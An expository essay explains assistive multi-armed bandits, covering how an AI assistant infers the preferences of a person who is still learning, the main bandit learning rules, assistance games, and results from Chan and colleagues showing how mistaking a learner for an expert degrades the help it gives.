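# Assisting a human learner when the model of how they learn is wrong

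## Bandits, learning rules and assistants

A person who reorganises a desk seldom knows beforehand which layout will suit them. They may put the monitor on the left for a day, try it in the middle, then move it back. A new subscriber to a music service tries out genres in the same way. Suppose an AI assistant watches these choices and must help by proposing a layout or queueing the next album. It sees what the person picks but not how much they enjoyed it. To infer their tastes, it needs a model of how they turn experience into choices, and that model may be wrong. For example, the person may be more willing to try new things than the model assumes, or quicker to drop something after one bad day. The question is how such errors affect what the assistant concludes and how well it helps.

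The desk example comes from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, in which Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) argue that an assistant will infer the wrong preferences if it mistakes someone who is experimenting for someone with settled tastes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use films instead. A viewer samples a range of genres before finding that they like thrillers best, and a recommender has to interpret these choices. Real desks and films are too complicated for exact calculation, so much of the theory uses a simpler model of trial and error, the multi-armed bandit.

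### The bandit and its score

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among several options, or arms. Each arm gives random rewards from a fixed distribution that the player does not know. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward. In the desk example, each layout is an arm, each day is a round, and the day's comfort is the reward. The person's tastes stay the same, and only their knowledge of those tastes changes. They can learn more about the other layouts only by giving up days with the best one so far.

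The usual score is regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. Write $\mu_k$ for the average reward of arm $k$, $\mu^*$ for the average of the best arm, $a_s$ for the player's pull in round $s$, and $T_k(t)$ for the number of times the player has pulled arm $k$ by round $t$. Then

$$R(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_s}) = \sum_k (\mu^* - \mu_k)\,T_k(t).$$

If layouts A, B and C give a good day with probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, a person who tries B once and A three times has a regret of 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.0. Regret compares averages, so it doesn't depend on how those four days went.

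A learner is consistent if average regret per round, $R(t)/t$, goes to zero over time. Total regret can still grow. As Chan and colleagues report from the bandit literature, every strategy has some setting of the arms for which its expected regret grows at least logarithmically with time, and the best strategies match that rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a learner no-regret if total regret over $T$ rounds grows more slowly than $T$. Many different learning rules satisfy this condition because it restricts only results.

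### Beliefs as counts

In the Beta-Bernoulli bandit, each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, and each arm has its own unknown probability of giving 1. The learner's belief about that probability is a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $p$ and $q$, and a height proportional to $x^{p-1}(1-x)^{q-1}$. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. Each success adds one to $p$, and each failure adds one to $q$. The mean, $p/(p+q)$, is the learner's probability that the next pull will succeed. One good day with an untried layout moves the belief from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1) and the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. Chan and colleagues ran their experiments in this kind of bandit, with four arms, 50 rounds and flat starting beliefs.

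Suppose the person at the desk tries B on the first day, and it goes badly. They switch to A and have two good days, then a bad one. They have not tried C. Starting from flat beliefs, they now hold Beta(3,2) for A, with a mean of 0.60; Beta(1,2) for B, with a mean of 0.33; and Beta(1,1) for C, with a mean of 0.50. Their choice on the fifth day depends on their learning rule, the procedure a learner uses to turn past pulls and rewards into the next choice.

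### Five learners and an expert

An epsilon-greedy learner picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best record. Chan and colleagues searched for the ε that performed best in their bandit and chose 0.1. Here A has the best record, so the learner will very likely pick A. Because the random picks never stop, the learner keeps losing 0.02 of expected reward per round even after finding out that C is the best layout. This loss is small, but it rules out consistency.

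A Thompson sampler picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. It does this by drawing one value at random from its belief about each arm and pulling the arm with the highest draw. The belief about C, the untried layout, is flat and produces high draws fairly often, so C gets more than a third of the picks. As evidence accumulates, the beliefs narrow and the share of picks going to inferior arms falls toward zero, so Thompson sampling is consistent.

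Win-stay-lose-shift requires no beliefs about the arms. The learner repeats an arm after a reward and otherwise switches to another at random. A gave no reward yesterday, so the learner leaves it, although it has the best record of the three. The learner never settles on one arm, and with the true probabilities above they would spend about 49 per cent of their days on C in the long run, 30 per cent on A and 21 per cent on B, and lose 0.14 per round.

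An upper-credible-limit learner scores each arm by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, then chooses with some noise. Chan and colleagues include this rule because researchers have used it to model human behaviour in bandits. The rule does not fix the size of the bonus or the amount of noise. If the bonus is one standard deviation of the learner's belief about an arm, A scores 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80, C scores 0.50 + 0.29 = 0.79 and B scores 0.33 + 0.24 = 0.57. If a lead of 0.1 also makes an arm 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, the learner is almost as likely to choose C as A.

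The Gittins index rule takes more explaining. It is the solution to a slightly different problem, in which play has no end date and each round's reward counts for less than the last by a constant discount factor γ. For that problem the rule is Bayes-optimal: given the learner's starting beliefs, no other rule has a higher expected total. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, define the index of an arm whose record is in state $x$ as

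$$\nu(x) = \max_{\tau}\; \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r(X_t)\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]},$$

where $X_t$ is the record after $t$ further pulls, starting from $x$, $r$ is the expected reward given that record, and $\tau$ is the moment at which the learner drops the arm. The index is the best rate of reward the learner could get from this arm alone, if they were free to walk away whenever its record turned sour. They compute one index per arm and pull the arm with the highest. The surprise in Gittins's result was that these separate calculations suffice, since the work of solving for all the arms jointly grows exponentially with their number.

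For a discount factor of 0.75, Gittins's 1979 values, reprinted in the web entry *Gittens Index* (2019), are 0.66 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.43 for B. (The entry labels its columns and rows as wins and losses, but the numbers are the two Beta parameters, which include the flat prior.) So the learner stays with A despite the bad day. A success always raises an arm's index, so this learner too stays with an arm after a success, but does not necessarily leave it after one failure. Chakravorty and Mahajan also report that the learner eventually settles on one arm for good, and that with positive probability it is the wrong one, so the learner is not consistent. Settling can still be worthwhile under a discounted objective, because the gains from further exploration come late and count for little.

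The Gittins and upper-credible-limit rules are defined differently but closely related. For bandits with bell-curve rewards, *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that the Gittins index approaches an upper quantile of the learner's belief about the arm as the learner becomes more patient. This quantile is roughly the highest value the arm could plausibly have, which is similar to what an upper-credible-limit score measures.

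The noisy expert already knows the best arm, so has nothing to learn. The expert picks that arm except for random slips, to which Chan and colleagues give the same probability as the random picks of their epsilon-greedy learner. If C is the best layout, the expert picks C on the fifth day, barring a slip, whatever happened during the first four days at the desk.

The table gives the chance of each pick on day five, calculated with ε = 0.1, the one-standard-deviation bonus and a discount factor of 0.75.

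| Who is choosing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 93% | 3% | 3% |
| Thompson sampler | 51% | 12% | 36% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift learner | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Upper-credible-limit learner | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Gittins index learner | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy expert, if C is best | 3% | 3% | 93% |

### From behaviour back to rewards

An assistant has to work through such a table in the opposite direction, from the pick to the values behind it. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward function and searches for behaviour that gets a high reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the central assumption of inverse reinforcement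 learning "demonstration by expert": the person acts so as to maximise the reward that the observer is trying to find. Even under this assumption, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. A function that assigns the same number to everything makes any behaviour optimal, so every method needs a further principle, such as a prior, to choose among the candidates.

People also slip, and the most common way to allow for slips is the Boltzmann-rational model. It gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

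$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}.$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. With β = 10 and the true values of the three layouts, a Boltzmann-rational person picks C 87 per cent of the time, A 12 per cent and B 2 per cent. They make worse mistakes less often, whereas the noisy expert picks A and B equally often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the use of this model in inverse reinforcement learning to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007 and Ziebart and colleagues in 2008.

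Boltzmann noise describes someone who optimises the true reward $R$ imperfectly, and who favours C as strongly on the first day as on the hundredth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that it is not itself a model of learning or exploration. To describe a learner, they replace $R$ with the learner's current estimate of it, and assume that the estimates approach the truth fast enough for the total error over $T$ rounds to grow more slowly than $T$.

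The inverse bandit is the task of estimating arm values from a learner's pulls without seeing the rewards. Chan and colleagues point out that this is harder than watching a noisy expert, because a learner's pulls depend on one another through rewards that the assistant never sees. A noisy expert's pulls are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so the assistant can simply count them.

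### Assistance games

Knowing someone's reward function is not enough to help them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot which learns from a person's mornings that coffee is desirable should not start trying to get coffee for itself. They also object that plain inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person behaves efficiently, so it cannot account for teaching, where a person does something in a roundabout way to show how it works.

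Their remedy is the assistance game, which they introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both their actions and a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human observes its value. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

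One of their examples shows how the teaching comes about. A person needs paperclips and staples; a paperclip is worth θ to them and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two items, and then the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Acting alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that expects this behaviour and starts with a flat belief about θ concludes only that θ is above one half. It makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would be worth 50. So the person does better to make one paperclip and one staple, worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, if the robot will understand this as a sign that they are nearly indifferent.

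The example works because the person knows that θ is 0.52. Someone in front of an unfamiliar desk has no such number to convey, but work on assistance games has mostly kept the 2016 assumption that the human knows the objective. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and the human sees the goal from the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines the problem so that the human knows the objective. In the repeated games of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the preference may change from one round to the next, but the human observes it each time before acting. The human and assistant learn to coordinate in those games, but neither has to discover what the human likes.

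Chan and colleagues dropped the assumption in 2019. In their assistive bandit, a learner proposes arms, an assistant decides which arm to pull, and only the learner sees the reward.

### Three ways to be wrong about a learner

The assistant interprets each human action through a model of the person, whether or not the person knows the reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* states this dependence exactly: the change in the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done had θ been different. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that an assistant with a poor model of human behaviour could therefore do badly with real people. For a person who is still learning, the policy is a learning rule. The assumed rule is the one designers built or trained the assistant for, and the actual rule is the one the person follows. Misspecification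 is any difference between the assumed and the actual model of the person, and it comes in three kinds.

The assistant may mistake a learner for an expert. In the earlier example, a person tried layout B once and A three times. An assistant that started with no view about which layout is best, and that assumes the person is a noisy expert with ε = 0.1, is now 99.9 per cent sure that A is best. The person, who saw the rewards, gives A a 51 per cent chance. The best layout is in fact C, which the person has not tried yet, but the assistant gives it only about one chance in 22,000.

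The assistant may instead allow for learning but assume the wrong rule. Suppose the person moves from A to C on day five. An assistant built for win-stay-lose-shift concludes with certainty that the last day with A went badly. But a person using Thompson sampling would have left A with probability 0.24 even if all three days with A had gone well, and the assistant would then have recorded a failure that never happened.

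The assistant may also have the right rule with the wrong parameters, and this is not always a minor mistake. Doubling the uncertainty bonus of the upper-credible-limit learner in the table lowers the chance of choosing A from 50 to 30 per cent and raises the chance of choosing C from 45 to 66 per cent. The Gittins learner's choice can change altogether. Chakravorty and Mahajan report that as the discount factor approaches 1, the rule tends towards pulling the arm with the fewest failures, so a sufficiently patient learner with the same four-day history switches from A to C. Chan and colleagues tested assistants on people they were not trained for, but they varied only the rule and kept each rule's parameters at a single setting, so their comparison does not measure the effect of a wrong parameter.

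## How an assistant can help someone who is still learning

The assistant may be able to lower the person's regret without seeing any rewards, depending on when each of them chooses and how much the person's choices reveal.

### One round

In each round of the assistive bandit, the person proposes an arm $h_t$, based on the arms pulled so far and their rewards. The assistant then pulls an arm $a_t$, either the one proposed or another, based on all the proposals and pulls so far. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what reward it gave. In the desk example, the person asks for the monitor on the left, the assistant puts it there or somewhere else, and the person works with it for the day.

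The assistant can always match the person's own performance by pulling whichever arm they propose. Chan and colleagues point out that no pair of person and assistant can beat the best ordinary bandit player, because the assistant never has more information about the arms than a player who sees the rewards from the same sequence of pulls.

How much an assistant can help depends on how well the learner does alone. In his undergraduate thesis, *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Chan (2017) simulated a four-armed bandit with 15 rounds, in which the best possible strategy earns 10.25 successes on average. A Gittins index learner earned 10.25 unaided, and the assistant Chan trained for it almost never intervened. A win-stay-lose-shift learner earned 8.48 alone, which left much more room for an assistant to help.

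### Taking turns, or letting the assistant go first

Chan and colleagues also studied two other arrangements. In one, turn-taking, the person and the assistant alternate choosing and pulling an arm. This can be harder for the pair, because the assistant must act in early rounds, when it knows little, and the person must act in late rounds, when the best arm may already be clear and a mistake only lowers the reward.

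In the assistant-first arrangement (the paper's term is preemptive), the assistant either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. It sees the person's choice only in rounds when it lets them choose, so it has to weigh watching the person against acting on what it already knows.

Chan's thesis has a small example of this trade-off. Every morning a person drinks tea or coffee. One is worth 1 point to them and the other nothing, but they do not yet know which. They lose 0.1 points if they make the drink themselves. If the person knew their taste, the assistant should wait one morning, see what they make, and make the same drink from then on. When the person doesn't know, their first drink is a guess, and an assistant following this plan keeps serving it, which yields 0.5 points a day on average.

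A better assistant makes a drink on the first morning so that the person finds out whether they like it. On the second morning it lets the person make their own drink and watches which one they choose. From the third morning it makes that drink, and the person gets the full point every day. Over 15 days, the expected totals are 14.4 points for this plan, 13.0 for the person alone and 7.4 for the plan designed for someone who already knows their taste.

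The right plan depends on the learner. A person who expects both drinks to be awful, and always picks the one with the higher estimate, will stick with the first one they try, because it beats their expectation even if it is worth nothing. The assistant that Chan trained for this person made each drink once before letting them choose. A third simulated person learned their taste after one drink but then made the right one only 80 per cent of the time, and the assistant watched for two or more mornings before it took over.

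Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in the four-armed bandit with the assistant going first. The trained assistant first explores by pulling the arms evenly, so that the person gets a fair idea of each. It then observes which arm the person picks, and in the remaining rounds it exploits that information by pulling the arm it estimates is best. An assistant trained for a noisy expert skips the exploration.

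In the thesis, which used the assistant-first arrangement and made consulting the person free, this helped some learners much more than others. Win-stay-lose-shift learners rose from 8.48 to 9.94 successes, about four-fifths of the way to the optimum. Epsilon-greedy learners rose only from 9.19 to 9.42 and Thompson samplers from 9.24 to 9.38, less than a quarter of the way. Each type of learner had an assistant trained for its own rule.

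### Why the assistant has to assume a learning rule

Finding the best assistant means solving a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a hidden state changes from step to step with known probabilities and the decision-maker acts on indirect signs of it. In the assistive bandit, the hidden state contains the arm values, which stay fixed, and the person's internal state, which is the information they carry between rounds and use to choose. For most of the learners described earlier, this information is a count of successes and failures on each arm. When the assistant pulls an arm, the reward changes the person's counts, and the assistant can observe that change only through the person's next proposal.

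Suppose the assistant goes first at the desk and sets up B once, then A three times. It does not know how the four days went. B had zero or one good days and A had zero to three, so there are eight possible records. Starting from flat beliefs, the assistant gives each record a probability of one-eighth. It then lets the person choose, and they pick C, which they have never tried.

If the person is an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, the assistant should now be 94 per cent sure that the day with B went badly. After a good day, the person would have estimated B at 0.67 and the untried C at 0.50, and would have picked C only when choosing at random. If the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, their pick depends only on the last day with A, so the chance that the day with B went badly stays at 50 per cent. The assistant cannot turn the pick into probabilities without some assumption about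 the learning rule.

More generally, Chan proves in his thesis that if the human's policy is fixed and known, the assistant's task reduces to a POMDP whose states combine the state of the world, the reward parameters and the human's memory. One could instead search for the best pair of policies for the human and the assistant, but the known methods take doubly exponential time. The solution would also assume that the person coordinates perfectly with a perfect assistant, which Chan considers unrealistic.

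Even when the assistant knows the rule the person follows, the problem grows quickly. If the assistant has spread 50 pulls about evenly over four arms, the person may hold any of about 33,000 records. In the original assistance game, the assistant needs only a probability distribution over the human's reward parameters. Chan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that when the human is still learning, the assistant needs a distribution over the human's own distribution. In the thesis, a standard planning method solved the tea-or-coffee problem, but in the four-armed bandit it helped only the win-stay-lose-shift learner and made the other four learners do worse. Chan therefore turned to training neural networks in simulation.

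### Help for a learner who favours the best record

Some help is possible under much weaker assumptions. Chan and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that if the person is more likely in every round to propose the arm with the best record than any other arm, some assistant makes the pair consistent, even if the person alone is not. An epsilon-greedy learner meets this condition for any ε below 1.

The assistant constructed in their proof sets aside certain rounds for forced trials of each arm. These rounds become ever rarer but never stop. In all other rounds, the assistant pulls the arm that the person has proposed most often so far. For example, the forced trials could fall on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with the arms taking turns. By round 10,000, there would have been 100 forced trials, or one per cent of all rounds, with 25 for each of four arms.

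The argument applies if one arm is strictly the best and the person's preference for the arm with the best record does not fade.

1. Every arm gets an unlimited number of pulls over time, and the person sees every result. By the law of large numbers, the average in their record for each arm approaches the true average. From some round on, the best arm therefore has the best record and keeps it.
2. After that round, the person proposes the best arm more often than any other. With four arms and ε = 0.1, they propose it 92.5 per cent of the time and each other arm 2.5 per cent of the time. Its count gains 0.9 per round, on average, on the count of any rival.
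3. A wrong arm may have collected more proposals early on, but that lead is finite, so the best arm overtakes it. The assistant then pulls the best arm in every round that it has not set aside for a forced trial.
4. From then on, the pair loses reward only in forced trials. Their share of all rounds goes to zero, and average regret goes to zero with it.

This assistant explores for someone who would settle too early, and it filters out random picks by following the long-run count. In the long run, it cuts the epsilon-greedy person's average loss at the desk from 0.02 a day to zero. It works without knowing ε, as long as the person favours the option with the best record.

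Even with this guarantee, Hadfield-Menell (2021) warns in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that such a pair may take arbitrarily long to settle on the best arm. The condition on the learner also matters. A win-stay-lose-shift learner does not meet it, because they look only at the last result. Suppose the assistant has come to favour layout A, which gives a good day half the time. After each good day the person proposes A again, and after each bad day they propose B or C at random. A gets half of the proposals and the other two get a quarter each, so A remains the most proposed layout, and the assistant may never leave it except for forced trials. The pair then loses 0.2 a day, more than the 0.14 that this person loses alone.

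### A poor strategy that reveals every reward

Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy for a learner on their own, but an assistant built for it can do far better. The learner leaves an arm at the first failure, so a visit to an arm with success rate $\mu$ lasts $1/(1-\mu)$ days on average, which is 2 days for A, 1.4 for B and 3.3 for C. Because the learner never settles on one arm, their regret without help grows linearly, reaching about 7 after 50 days and 72 after 500.

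In the assistive bandit, the same rule reveals every reward to the assistant. The person applies it to the arm that the assistant actually pulled, so proposing that arm again means it paid 1, and proposing any other arm means it paid 0. In symbols, $r_{t-1} = 1$ exactly when $h_t = a_{t-1}$. The following six days show how an assistant can decode a sequence of proposals.

| Day | Person proposes | Assistant sets up | How the day goes (only the person sees) | What the assistant learns from the proposal |
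|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Bad | Nothing yet |
| 2 | B | C | Good | A was bad on day 1 |
| 3 | C | C | Good | C was good on day 2 |
| 4 | C | C | Bad | C was good on day 3 |
| 5 | A | B | Bad | C was bad on day 4 |
| 6 | A | C | | B was bad on day 5 |

By the sixth morning, the assistant knows that A failed once, B failed once and C succeeded on two of three days. Starting from a uniform prior, it estimates their success rates at 0.33, 0.33 and 0.60, so it sets up C. The person has asked for A on three of the six days, more often than for any other layout, so an assistant that counted requests would have chosen A.

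Before each pull, the assistant has recovered every earlier reward, so it has the same record as a bandit player who sees the rewards directly. It can therefore apply any bandit strategy, including the best one. This completes the general proof of Proposition 5, which states that with a win-stay-lose-shift learner and rewards of 0 or 1, some assistant brings the pair's regret down to the lowest possible in the ordinary bandit.

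The simulations came close to this. Chan and colleagues report that, over 50 rounds with four arms, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5 with an assistant trained for that rule, while the best unassisted learner had a regret of 3.2. They attribute the gap to imperfect training. Hadfield-Menell adds that the assistant often dropped an arm after a single failure, which the best strategy would not do.

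The person's proposals act here as a code, so they need not be sensible attempts to get a good reward. Chan and colleagues note that a person could propose one fixed arm after every success and another after every failure, and the assistant would learn just as much. But the assistant has to know which code the person uses. If it assumed the opposite rule, win-shift-lose-stay, it would conclude from the six days in the table that A and B had each succeeded on their only trial and that C had failed on two days out of three. It would then avoid C, the best layout. Hadfield-Menell warns that in the worst case, such a mismatch makes the pair minimise the person's reward, even though their choices reveal a great deal.

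The other two arrangements reduce this danger but have a drawback. When the person's own choice counts as the pull, signalling gives up some reward, and Chan and colleagues found win-stay-lose-shift less attractive there. Hadfield-Menell observes that this loss also breaks the tie between the two opposite codes. Staying with an arm that has just given a reward is then the better choice in itself, so the assistant has a reason to expect it.

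### How much the choices must reveal

Win-stay-lose-shift is easy to assist because its choices carry so much information. Proposition 6 turns this into a requirement on any learner. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $j^*$ be the best arm among $N$ that are equally likely to be best at the start, and suppose the assistant pulls a wrong arm in round $t$ with probability at most $f$. Then

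$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge (1-f)\log_2 N - 1.$$

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete evidence, and treats the assistant's pull in round $t$ as its guess at the best arm. Before the first proposal, the uncertainty about the best arm is $\log_2 N$ bits. If the assistant does not randomise, its guess depends only on the person's proposals. Someone who knew the guess would need at most 1 more bit to learn whether it is right. With probability at most $f$ it is wrong, and they would then need up to $\log_2(N-1)$ bits to learn which other arm is best. The proposals therefore leave at most $1 + f\log_2(N-1)$ bits of uncertainty, and must have supplied the rest. Replacing $N-1$ with $N$ gives the slightly weaker bound above.

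For four arms and an assistant that makes no errors, the bound is 1 bit. It falls to half a bit if the assistant may be wrong a quarter of the time, and to zero if it may be wrong half the time. The bound is loose, since naming one of four equally likely arms without error takes 2 bits. The proof allows 1 bit for uncertainty about whether the guess is right, even when there is no such uncertainty. With only two arms, the bound is never above zero.

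The person must also receive the information before they can pass it on. The best arm affects their choices only through the rewards they have seen, so their choices must carry at least as much information about those rewards as they do about the best arm. For regret to grow only logarithmically, the assistant's error rate has to fall roughly as one over the number of rounds, and the required information then approaches $\log_2 N - 1$ bits. No learner can provide this much unless the pair has tried every arm often enough. Chan and colleagues conclude that an assistant which always pulls the arm that currently looks best cannot achieve logarithmic regret, so the assistant has to explore on the person's behalf.

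Chan and colleagues also tested whether more informative learners are easier to help in practice. Their 12 simulated learners were four epsilon-greedy learners with ε from 0 to 0.1, six versions of Thompson sampling, a win-stay-lose-shift learner and a Gittins index learner. The Thompson sampling versions averaged different numbers of draws for each arm, from one to unlimited, and those that averaged more draws chose less randomly. For each pair of learner and assistant, the researchers measured the mutual information between the best arm and the learner's first five choices, and compared it with the pair's regret.

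The more the early choices revealed, the lower the regret with assistance (correlation −0.82). In the plot that Hadfield-Menell reprints, information ranges from about 0.1 to 0.3 bits and regret from about 3.5 to 5. Among both the epsilon-greedy learners and the Thompson samplers, those that chose less randomly tended to be easier to help. Randomness helps a lone learner explore, but an assistant can take over the exploring, and then the randomness mainly obscures what the person has learned.

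Ten of the 12 learners are variants of two rules, so the correlation is based on less independent evidence than 12 unrelated learners would provide. The amounts of information are also small. With 0.3 bits after five rounds, the bound implies that the assistant still pulls a wrong arm at least 35 per cent of the time at that point. The experiment therefore shows that more early information is correlated with better results later, but not that the assistant can identify the best arm after five choices.

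### Chan's second look at the work

Chan is now more critical of these results than the 2019 paper was. He most values the proof that an assistant can fail permanently if it mistakes a learner for an expert (Proposition 4), and perhaps also the use of deep reinforcement learning on a problem too large for the usual solvers. The paper called it surprising that a worse learner can be easier to help, but Chan says he found this pretty obvious. He thinks Proposition 6 largely serves to show that effort went into the paper. That seems too harsh, because Proposition 6 assumes no particular learning rule and so its limit applies to every assistant that has to find the best arm from someone's choices.

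Chan's main worry is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. The thesis began with a more general framework, in which the person and the assistant change the world through their actions. After reviewers of an early version questioned its scope and asked for theorems, the team narrowed the project to bandits. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that this got the paper published but removed most of what made the original framework interesting.

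The objection weakens some results more than others. Proposition 5 depends heavily on the simple setting. A day at a desk can have many levels of comfort, so a decision to stay or leave no longer reveals the exact reward. Proposition 2 needs only a learner who favours the option with the best record and sees the outcome of every trial, which is easier to imagine outside a bandit. But both proofs assume that the person keeps following the same rule however often the assistant overrides them. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they had used simple strategies in place of real human behaviour.

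Chan also believes that hardly anyone in AI safety built on the paper, mainly because assistance games proved too hard to apply to large models. By 2022 the usual method was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network to score well on it. In that method, no human acted alongside the AI system, and people's uncertainty about what they want was not explicitly modeled. Work on assisting learners continued elsewhere. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who prefer small, steady gains to large, uncertain ones, and presents an algorithm that corrects for this bias. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to the problem of inferring a learner's preferences. If Chan were to redo the paper, he would replace most of the theorems and some of the experiments with a simple application to real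 human data.

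## What goes wrong when a learner is taken for an expert

Chan and colleagues point out that methods that learn people's preferences from their choices, such as those behind news feeds and film recommendations, usually treat the person as a noisy expert. If the person really is one, the assistant can help simply by counting their proposals and always pulling the arm they have proposed most often. This goes wrong when the person is still finding out what they like.

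### An expert who sometimes slips

Suppose the person's proposals are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Write $f_i$ for the probability that they propose arm $i$, and suppose this probability is highest for the best arm, $j^*$. In Proposition 1, Chan and colleagues prove that the counting assistant's total expected regret then satisfies

$$E[R(T)] \le \sum_{i \ne j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

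The right-hand side does not depend on the number of rounds, $T$, so the total loss stays below a fixed amount however long the pair continues. No ordinary bandit player can guarantee this, because for some settings of the arms their regret must grow at least logarithmically with $T$.

The assistant pulls a wrong arm $i$ only when that arm has at least as many proposals as the best one. The probability of this after $t$ rounds is at most $e^{-t(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i})^2}$, by a Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average. These probabilities shrink exponentially, so their sum over all rounds is finite. Multiplying each arm's sum by its loss per pull and adding the results gives the bound on expected total loss.

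A four-arm example adds layout D, which gives a good day with probability 0.4, to layouts A (0.5), B (0.3) and C (0.7). As in the earlier four-arm example, ε = 0.1 gives the favoured layout, here C, a probability of 0.925 and each of the others 0.025. The squared difference between the square roots of these two probabilities is 0.646. The gaps between C and the other three layouts add up to 0.9, so the bound is 0.9/0.646, or about 1.4 good days.

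The expert alone would lose 0.0225 a day and pass that total in about two months. With a counting assistant that breaks ties at random, the expected total loss is only about 0.05, nearly all of it in the first two days. The bound stays finite even if the expert picks at random nine times out of ten, though it rises to about 98.

Proposition 3 drops the independence requirement. If the person proposes the best arm most often in the long run, that arm's count eventually takes the lead for good, and the counting assistant then pulls only that arm, so the pair is consistent. However, this condition must hold while the assistant is choosing the pulls, and a competent learner who would meet it when working alone may fail to meet it with the assistant.

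### One bad day with a new layout

In Proposition 4, Chan and colleagues pair the counting assistant with a greedy learner, who always proposes the arm with the highest estimated reward. They prove that this pair is inconsistent on at least one bandit. Their proof uses a bandit with two arms, where the learner already knows the average reward of one and has not yet tried the other.

Suppose someone has used one desk layout for years and knows it is worth 0.45 a day on average. A new layout would give a good day, worth 1, with probability 0.8. The person starts with a flat belief about the new layout, so they estimate its value at 0.50 and propose it first. If two layouts have been proposed equally often, the assistant sets up the one the person proposed that day. If the first day goes badly, which has probability 0.2, the person and the assistant continue as follows.

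| Day | Person's estimate of the new layout | Person proposes | Proposals so far (new, old) | Assistant sets up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | New | 1, 0 | New (a bad day) |
| 2 | 0.33 | Old | 1, 1 | Old |
| 3 | 0.33 | Old | 1, 2 | Old |
| 100 | 0.33 | Old | 1, 99 | Old |

After the second day, the person gets no further evidence about the new layout, so their estimate stays at 0.33 and they keep proposing the old one. Each proposal adds to the old layout's lead, and the pair loses 0.35 a day forever. The general proof likewise shows that once the person and assistant both choose the known arm in the same round, they do so in every later round, and that there is a positive probability of reaching such a round. The tie-breaking rule affects only that probability. If the assistant stayed with the previous day's layout after a tie, the new layout would get a second day, but there would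 still be a 0.04 probability of both days going badly.

The assistant does not cause all of this failure, because a greedy learner can also get stuck alone. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy strategy misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, which is enough to make expected regret grow linearly. In the desk example, the greedy person would abandon the new layout for good about 25 per cent of the time on their own and about 21 per cent of the time with the counting assistant. The assistant does slightly better because a few good days give the new layout a lead in proposals, which can keep it in use through a run of bad days. Proposition 4 therefore shows only that the assistant can fail to rescue a learner, not that it does harm.

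Taking a learner for an expert can also do harm. Suppose the person in the example is instead an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, who proposes the layout with the better estimate 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time. Without assistance, they recover from a bad first day because their random picks keep bringing them back to the new layout until they can see from its results that it is better. After that, they lose only 0.0175 a day.

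The counting assistant treats those random picks as slips and overrides them, so the person can get stuck with the old layout. This happens if they propose the new layout on the first day (probability 0.95), the day goes badly (0.2), they propose the old layout on the second day (0.95) and the assistant never sets up the new one again (0.9). The probability of all four is 0.16. When they all happen, the pair loses 0.35 a day for ever, twenty times what the person loses in the long run when working alone. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in any other case, the average long-run loss would be 0.057 a day, more than three times the loss without help.

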